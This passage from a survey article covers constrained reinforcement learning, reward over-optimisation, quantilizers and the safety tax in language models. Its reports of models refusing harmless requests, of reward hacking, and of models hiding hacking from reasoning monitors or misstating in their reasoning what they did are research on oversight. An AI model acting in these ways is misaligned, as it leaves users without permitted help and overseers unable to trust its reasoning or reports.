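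A low K_I makes the violation last a long time. A high K_I makes x oscillate, because λ keeps rising while x is above the limit of 3. With K_I = 25, λ has reached 6.1 by the time x returns to the limit, which pushes x well below it.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the rule:

λ = max(0, K_P·(J_C − d) + K_I·(accumulated violation) + K_D·(latest rise in cost))

This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, probably the most widely used type of control in industry. The proportional term reacts to a violation at once and disappears when the violation ends, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, before the cost reaches the limit. In the example, a derivative term with a weight of 1 alone would halve the speed at which x reaches 3. The table shows the effect of the other two terms.

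| K_I | K_P | Highest x | Lowest x afterwards | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.86 | 3.00 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.47 | 3.00 | 4 |
| 25 | 0 | 3.60 | 2.68 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 8 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 0.16 |

Real cost estimates are noisy, and averaging them takes time, so a designer cannot simply choose a very high K_I, as the table would suggest. If the averaging adds a lag with a time constant of 0.1, integral control alone becomes unstable once K_I exceeds 24. With K_P = 8, the loop remains stable at K_I = 25.

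The proofs that Lagrangian training converges have the opposite weakness. They assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, as in the first row, so many versions of the policy may break the limit before the multiplier is large enough to enforce it. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, where only the final policy counts, but they matter for a robot that learns on real hardware.

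### What the benchmarks found

Joshua Achiam and colleagues had tried to avoid such violations in 2017 with constrained policy optimisation, or CPO. It allows each update to move the policy only a small distance, δ, and chooses the update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. The accompanying theorem says that the true cost can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's choices cause in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400·ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.07.

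In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. Its robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. A robot earns reward by reaching goals in an arena and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, and the hazards often lie on the way to the goal. According to Stooke and colleagues, the simple Lagrangian method matched or outperformed CPO in the original comparison.

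Stooke and colleagues found overshoot or oscillation in most Safety Gym environments when they used integral control alone. Adding a proportional term damped these across a wide range of values for the integral gain, K_I. In one Doggo task, a K_I of 0.1 also removed the oscillation, but noise made the Lagrange multiplier, λ, swing between extremes, and the robot earned less reward in the long run. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, λ was steadier and the reward stayed high. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

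Stooke and colleagues' controller was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, much as the MIT rule's stability depended on the size of the command. If all rewards are ten times larger, the right λ is also ten times larger, and the controller behaves as though its gains were divided by ten. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling the cost's effect on each update to match the reward's. On a simple task, learning was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

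*Saute RL* (2022) questions how much PID control helps. Its method adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's inputs, so the policy can become more cautious as the budget runs out. In the comparison below, a simulated car drives to a goal. The percentiles show the cost that 90 and 99 per cent of runs did not exceed.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
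| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a penalty on the worst runs | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Here PID control lowered the average cost but not the cost of the worst runs, and the paper reports no significant difference from the plain Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks and the tuning. The PID controller in this comparison had a proportional gain of 0.1, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments. However, gains are hard to compare between tasks with different scales. PID control clearly damps oscillations in λ, but a limit on average cost still allows rare bad runs.

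Sauté removed nearly all of the safety cost while reducing reward by about 5 per cent, which is less than the spread between runs. On this task, then, the extra risk of the weaker methods did not improve their performance.

### When the reward is wrong

All of these methods assume that the reward and the cost measure what people care about. For language models, developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy reward. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

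In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the over-optimisation of proxy rewards. Using people as judges would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the language models' answers.

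They optimised against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling takes n answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to train the language model.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give it than the original was. The KL is the average of this number over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it is

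KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With the distance defined as d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score R, which starts at zero:

Best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score has slope α − 2β·d, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, all of the improvement is gone. Halving β doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the start. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

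As an illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The proxy score, meanwhile, keeps rising, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 1,400. The first ten answers provide most of the benefit, so stopping well short of the peak loses little of it.

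Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Two errors explain the shape of the curves. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for high noise. When the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy. But it still rises, so noise alone cannot explain why it eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even after it has stopped helping.

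Larger proxy reward models and more training data made the gold score more robust, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Training new reward models on fresh data can also move the peak in the gold score. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β·d·ln k compared with a single stage. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula but did not test it. Retraining in stages resembles the windsurfing approach to controller design.

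The experiment leaves out the difference between what people label as good and what they want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves not to hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models could not do.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests whether they show the same pattern. GPT-4 judged how often the model's answers beat human ones, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Because GPT-4's judgement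 is itself a proxy, the fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it peaks.

### The KL penalty

Developers commonly limit over-optimisation with the drift penalty from the first section. They base it on the KL, so training maximises the average of

proxy reward − w·KL

where w is the weight of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

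Suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times and the proxy mistakenly scores this answer 5 points above all others. The best policy gives the bad answer 13 per cent of the time with w = 1 and 96 per cent of the time with w = 0.5. A penalty that seems to work can therefore fail after a modest change in its weight or an equivalent change in the scale of the rewards.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping it by hand would. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty protects against over-optimisation only when its weight happens to stop training near the peak gold score, which developers cannot locate without access to gold scores.

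### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, a method for limiting optimisation that comes with a guarantee. It starts from a base distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

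Let p(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let c(a) be its true cost, which is never negative but may be completely unknown. The quantilizer picks each action in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and never picks the others. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer includes only part of its probability.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and summing over all actions gives

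expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose q is 1 per cent and a random action from the base distribution has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The quantilizer's chance of causing one is then at most 0.1 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10 per cent. It reaches 10 per cent only if every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent, as would happen if the proxy rewarded precisely the wrong thing.

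The KL penalty does not provide this protection, because it limits an average rather than the change in each action's probability. This quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6. A policy constrained only to stay within that divergence could raise the chance of disaster from 0.1 per cent to about 75 per cent.

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. It can choose an answer only if that answer is among the n drafts, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single draft. Best-of-100 sampling has the same bound as a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent. At n = 60,000, the bound is useless for any failure that occurs more than once in 60,000 drafts.

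The bound is uninformative once the base chance of disaster reaches q, so with a base chance of 0.1 per cent, q must be well above 0.1 per cent. Long tasks make the risk much harder to limit. If an agent takes 20 actions in a row and each has up to a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster can reach 88 per cent. Choosing among complete 20-step plans does not solve the problem, because the base chance of disaster for a whole plan is about 2 per cent, which is more than q.

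The guarantee also requires a base distribution that is safe and useful. A quantilizer will not find the actions needed for a task if people almost never take them, and it may make a common human mistake far more often than people do.

A quantilizer's guarantee comes from limiting how strongly it selects for proxy reward. This also limits what it can achieve, and some critics object that it is only a maximiser with a limited search. Picking from the top 1 per cent of actions amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the top 1 per cent of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1 per cent average 3.4. Moving from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent therefore increases the average gain over the mean by about a quarter, but it raises the upper bound on harm tenfold.

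### Safety measures are proxies too

Optimisation can undermine a measure of safety as well as a measure of performance. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Penalising these signs during training can make the reasoning less reliable for detecting reward hacking.

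*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage with more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement while hacking increased.

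In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26 per cent rise in hacking. Models often find more shortcuts as training continues, even without such a penalty.

A Lagrangian controller would not have corrected the problem. If its cost had been the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, that cost would have fallen and the controller would have lowered λ. The X-15's gain changer failed in a similar way when large commands masked the oscillation it was supposed to detect, although that masking did not result from training.

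Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. Under this policy, developers give up one way of discouraging bad behaviour so that they can still use the reasoning to detect it. This seems worthwhile as long as they have other ways to discourage the behaviour, such as checking the solutions themselves.

Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to hack their training tasks. When the researchers added a KL penalty, the models still hacked, but wrote in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would have written ordinary problem-solving text, so the penalty is small for such text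 and large for an open plan to cheat. However, the models showed more misaligned behaviour outside the training tasks without the penalty, so removing it would not have been clearly safer.

Reward hacking may now be declining in the strongest models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The reliability of such a finding depends on how the testers detect cheating. Inspecting what a model did to the task is much more reliable than searching its reasoning for an admission, since in Google's run admissions became rarer as the signs of cheating increased.

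## What safety training costs language models, 2022–2026

A Lagrange multiplier measures how much performance falls as a constraint tightens. Researchers have measured a similar loss in language models by testing their abilities before and after safety training. Their estimates range from no loss to about two-thirds of a model's reasoning score.

### The alignment tax

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues studied the alignment tax, the loss of ability that can result from training a model to behave as people want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues measured such a loss at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to follow instructions. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward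 model for reinforcement learning. In 85 per cent of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3.

However, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to use unaligned models that were better at these tasks.

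Their remedy was to mix in text from GPT-3's original training. To the usual objective, the proxy reward minus a KL penalty, they added the average of

γ·(log-probability of the original text)

where γ is the weight of the added text. This reduced the losses on every test, and people liked the answers about as much as before, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A heavier KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. A likely reason is that the penalty only limits changes in the model's answers to the training requests, whereas the original text covers many skills that those requests rarely use.

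InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, so this tax came mostly from training it to follow instructions. Later studies measured what models lose when they learn to refuse.

### Half the reasoning score in ten minutes

For reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, researchers define the safety tax as a change in score:

tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after

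*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same difference for general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The definition should leave open whether the loss is inevitable, because that is a question for experiments.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had made it by training an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked examples of reasoning. Huang's team fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, in five passes, and compared two sets of answers. In the DirectRefusal set, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the SafeChain set, a larger reasoning model wrote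 a long, varied chain of reasoning for each question.

The reasoning score below is the average score on two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, according to a classifier.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average reasoning | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
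| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below its level before reasoning training. This safety training took only ten minutes on eight graphics cards. Training with SafeChain halved the harmful score and cut the reasoning score by 7.1 points. Reasoning training had more than tripled the harmful score, so safety training was partly repairing damage from the previous stage.

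Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO-32B lost 8 points, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5. Since LIMO-32B lost ability without becoming safer, the loss cannot simply be a result of improved safety.

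The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40 to 30 per cent means three more wrong answers. The drop on MATH500, which has 500 problems, is much better evidence. The harmful score also includes some trivial cases, such as an answer the classifier flagged for telling the user a Spanish swear word. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples, and left open whether reinforcement learning would cause the same loss.

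### Shared parameters or unfamiliar text

One explanation for the tax is that safety and reasoning depend on the same parameters. Let s be the small change to the weights that improves safety fastest, and r the one that improves reasoning fastest. A step of size η in the direction s changes the reasoning score by approximately

η·(s·r)

where s·r is the sum of the products of their components. If s·r is negative, the safety update makes reasoning worse.

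This suggests a repair called gradient projection, which removes the part of s that opposes r:

s′ = s − (s·r/|r|²)·r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8), then s′ = (0, 0.8). The corrected step no longer harms reasoning, but it improves safety only 64 per cent as fast as s, because s′·s = 0.64. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a method of this type.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely small steps. For finite steps, curvature adds a loss proportional to the square of the step size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature also matters in the opposite case, where fine-tuning on an unrelated task erodes safety. Even if the first updates avoid the directions on which safety depends, curvature gradually bends later updates towards them. Recalculating the projection at every step or taking smaller steps reduces this problem.

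The other explanation is that the loss comes from the training text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in the training examples. If the model gives a word probability p, training pushes that word's internal score up in proportion to 1 − p, so a word with a probability of 0.1 gets nine times the push of a word with a probability of 0.9. Text that the model would hardly ever have written therefore changes it much more. Huang and colleagues had suspected something like this, because SafeChain's answers came from a relative of the DeepSeek model that lost only 1 point.

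The explanations can both be true. Unfamiliar text causes larger updates, and larger updates to shared parameters do more damage.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation by having the model rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words before training. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, the researchers kept the original. Everything else about the training stayed the same.

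They mainly used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model. It initially scored 57.8 on reasoning and gave safe responses 38.3 per cent of the time.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
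| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the training examples recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the reasoning score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, but only to 60.1 after training on the rewritten examples.

In a further test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent as the share of rewritten examples increased from 0 to 100 per cent. The trained model's answers to mathematics problems also became more like the original model's. These results support the familiarity explanation, but rewriting changes more than familiarity. The two sets that gained most were DirectRefusal, which repeats one sentence of reasoning, and R1-ACT, which follows a fixed three-step template. The original examples may have taught the model to reason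 by formula, and rewriting may have helped by restoring variety.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had the model write the safety examples from scratch. Suppose p is the model's distribution of answers to a question, α is the probability that its answer is safe, and p⁺ is the same distribution with the unsafe answers removed. For any source r that gives only safe answers,

KL(r, p) = −ln α + KL(r, p⁺)

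The first term is unavoidable, and it equals 1.6 if the model answers safely 20 per cent of the time. The second term is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own safe answers are the closest possible safe training material. Training on them does not by itself guarantee that the model keeps its skills.

A model that seldom refuses harmful questions produces few safe answers to learn from. ThinkSafe therefore tells the model that a question is harmful and that it should refuse, records its reasoning and reply, and discards the responses that a safety classifier rejects. The researchers then remove the instruction from the remaining examples and train the model on them, along with its own answers to harmless questions.

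They tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the smallest and largest Qwen3 models among them. The figure for harmful answers is the average over three tests, and over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless questions that the model refused.

| Training | Reasoning, 0.6B | Harmful answers, 0.6B | Over-refusal, 0.6B | Reasoning, 8B | Harmful answers, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B |
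|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 63% | 5% | 76.1 | 26% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 40.6 | 31% | 84% | 78.0 | 18% | 38% |
| SafeChain | 39.9 | 60% | 0% | 78.7 | 39% | 1% |
| STAR-1 | 41.7 | 48% | 22% | 78.6 | 18% | 7% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.0 | 37% | 6% | 78.4 | 6% | 1% |

ThinkSafe lowered the smallest model's reasoning score by 1 point, and the other three methods lowered it by 3 to 5. None of the four lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score, not even DirectRefusal, which had lowered the score of Huang's model by 31 points. One difference is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. When Xie's team also tried a version of LoRA with rewritten examples, safe responses rose to 98.7 per cent and the reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. The loss in reasoning therefore depends heavily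 on how much of the model the training can change, as we would expect from the shared-parameters explanation.

The best evidence for the other explanation, that the loss depends on which model wrote the examples, comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They generated safety examples with two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and trained each model on the other's examples. Both lost reasoning ability. The Qwen model lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it was trained on its own examples. The two sets were generated by the same method and by models of about the same size, so the difference came from which model wrote the text. The Qwen model gave each token of its own examples a typical probability of 65 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for tokens in STAR-1's examples.

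However, familiar text alone is not enough to preserve reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's reasoning score fell from 67.6 to 64.1 when the researchers removed the reasoning from the refusals, even though the model had written all of its training text.

### Removing the conflict between updates

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with gradient projection. A language model grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful alternatives. Training mixes these requests with mathematics, coding and general questions. At each step, the method removes the part of the safety update that conflicts with the reasoning update. It also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety update, so that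 less of that update is removed.

The researchers trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter results were as follows.

| Training | Average safety score | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

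General ability rose slightly in the other two sizes. Sun and colleagues write that the projection effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof covers only the first-order loss. The score on LiveCodeBench, one of the two coding tests, also fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop that the average does not show. Removing the projection lowered the MATH500 score by only 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2. Most of the ability survived without the projection, perhaps because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses.

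Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The exception is a SAVeR² run on the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Safe answers rose from 94.6 to 98.8 per cent, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.3 points. This suggests that the loss of capability can be small in a large model, although a knowledge test may miss damage to long chains of reasoning.

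Model merging, an older remedy, combines the weights of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after alignment. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues found that it worked best of the several methods they compared, but a slight loss remained.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its reasoning ability and still become less useful because it refuses too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also has 200 harmful questions with similar wording. For example, a harmless question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Without the harmful questions, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything.

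In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of harmless questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The researchers concluded that such models react to words instead of meaning. Removing Llama 2's standard safety instructions cut full refusals of harmless questions to 14 per cent. Adding such instructions to a Mistral model that had answered almost everything reduced harmful answers but raised full refusals of harmless questions from 0.8 to 9.6 per cent. GPT-4 did well on both harmless and harmful questions, fully refusing 6.4 per cent of the former and failing to refuse only one of the latter.

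XSTest soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder questions. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, along with 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the leading models refused.

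Some of the hard prompts may deserve refusal. In a check against experts, the three-model vote wrongly accepted 16 per cent of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the candidates were harmful, 1.8 per cent of the accepted prompts would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, which is more than the whole hard subset. Models are also more likely to refuse these harmful prompts than the harmless ones.

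Among 32 language models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Anthropic's Claude models refused the most prompts of both kinds, and Mistral's models refused the fewest. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer harmless prompts but were also less safe.

### Along the frontier or beyond it

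A simple model explains the correlation. Suppose a language model gives each request a danger score and refuses requests that score above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful requests follow the same curve around a higher average. The separation is the distance between the two averages.

| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered, separation of 2 | Harmful requests answered, separation of 3 |
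|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |

Lowering a model's threshold for refusal reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals. The model can improve on both if it better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If many language models have similar separation but different thresholds, the safer models will also refuse more harmless requests, as they did in OR-Bench.

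*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a model access to a document of 107 safety rules and lets it decide when to look something up. The model is trained first on examples from larger models, then with reinforcement learning that rewards both safe answers and answers to harmless requests.

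During reinforcement learning, the model tended to consult the rules too often. With a penalty of only 0.1 for each consultation, it stopped consulting them for borderline requests within 50 steps. The researchers instead gave more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer. If six of eight attempts at a request consult the rules and two do not, each of the two counts about 1.7 times as much as each of the six. This made consultation about 10 per cent less common than under standard reinforcement learning.

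The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests. The last column gives the separation that would produce these averages in the bell-curve model. This separation is only a rough guide because the tests contain different requests.

| System | Safe responses | Over-refusal | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.1 |
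| One added sentence about safety | 84.2% | 12.7% | 2.1 |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 2.2 |
| Access to the rules, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 2.6 |
| Access to the rules, full training | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.0 |

The added sentence and STAR-1 mostly moved the model along its existing frontier, while the full method moved the frontier a long way. Part of the improvement may be specific to the tests, because the harmless training requests came from OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts and OR-Bench's hard subset is one of the five over-refusal tests. Without that test, over-refusal was 4.1 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the model with no safety instruction, and the implied separation still rose from 2.4 to 4.1. A more serious concern is that the same classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training rewards and judged the results, so the model may have learned to score well with this classifier in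 particular.

Safety training with this method also reduced the model's capability. The fully trained model averaged 80.8 on general reasoning, 2.4 points below the untrained model with the same access to the rules.

SAVeR² gives a less favourable example. Before any safety training, its 7-billion-parameter model refused fewer than 5 per cent of harmless test requests. Safety training without harmless borderline requests made the model safe 99.0 per cent of the time but raised these refusals to 48 per cent. Adding such requests to the training cut over-refusal to 22 per cent and lowered safety to 96.1 per cent. The implied separation rose only from 2.4 to 2.5, so most of the change was a move along the frontier from an extreme position, where relaxing the threshold slightly lets through many more harmless requests.

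Language models are easy to teach to refuse. In Xie's experiments, training s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples raised its safe responses from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent, but the model then refused about half of XSTest's harmless questions, having refused none before. After training on the full R1-ACT set, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, the model answered 81 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions. After training on ten harmful examples from the same set, it answered 44 per cent.

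Scores for recent models also depend on which classifier judges the responses. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, refused 3.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, while Lee and colleagues, using a different classifier, found 0.4 per cent. The same model refused 15 per cent of OR-Bench's hard subset. These figures are for small open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

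### Safe models that reason well

A comparison by Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) suggests that reasoning and safety are not necessarily opposed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, by how often attempts to obtain harmful responses succeeded. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking.

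However, reasoning alone did not make a model safe. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, were among the most vulnerable and were consistently less safe than the models they were built from. SAVeR² and many of the ThinkSafe experiments started from this family. Their results therefore show how much performance a model loses when developers restore safety that reasoning training has weakened. The loss may be smaller for developers who train for both reasoning and safety from the beginning.

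Li and colleagues attribute the safest models' results partly to reasoning, because a model that reflects on its answer can notice when the answer is becoming harmful. But the developers also used different data and probably put different amounts of effort into safety, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. It also does not show how capable GPT-OSS would have been without safety training. The ranking leaves out refusals of harmless requests, so a model could rank high partly because it refuses readily.

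## How fast to change an AI system

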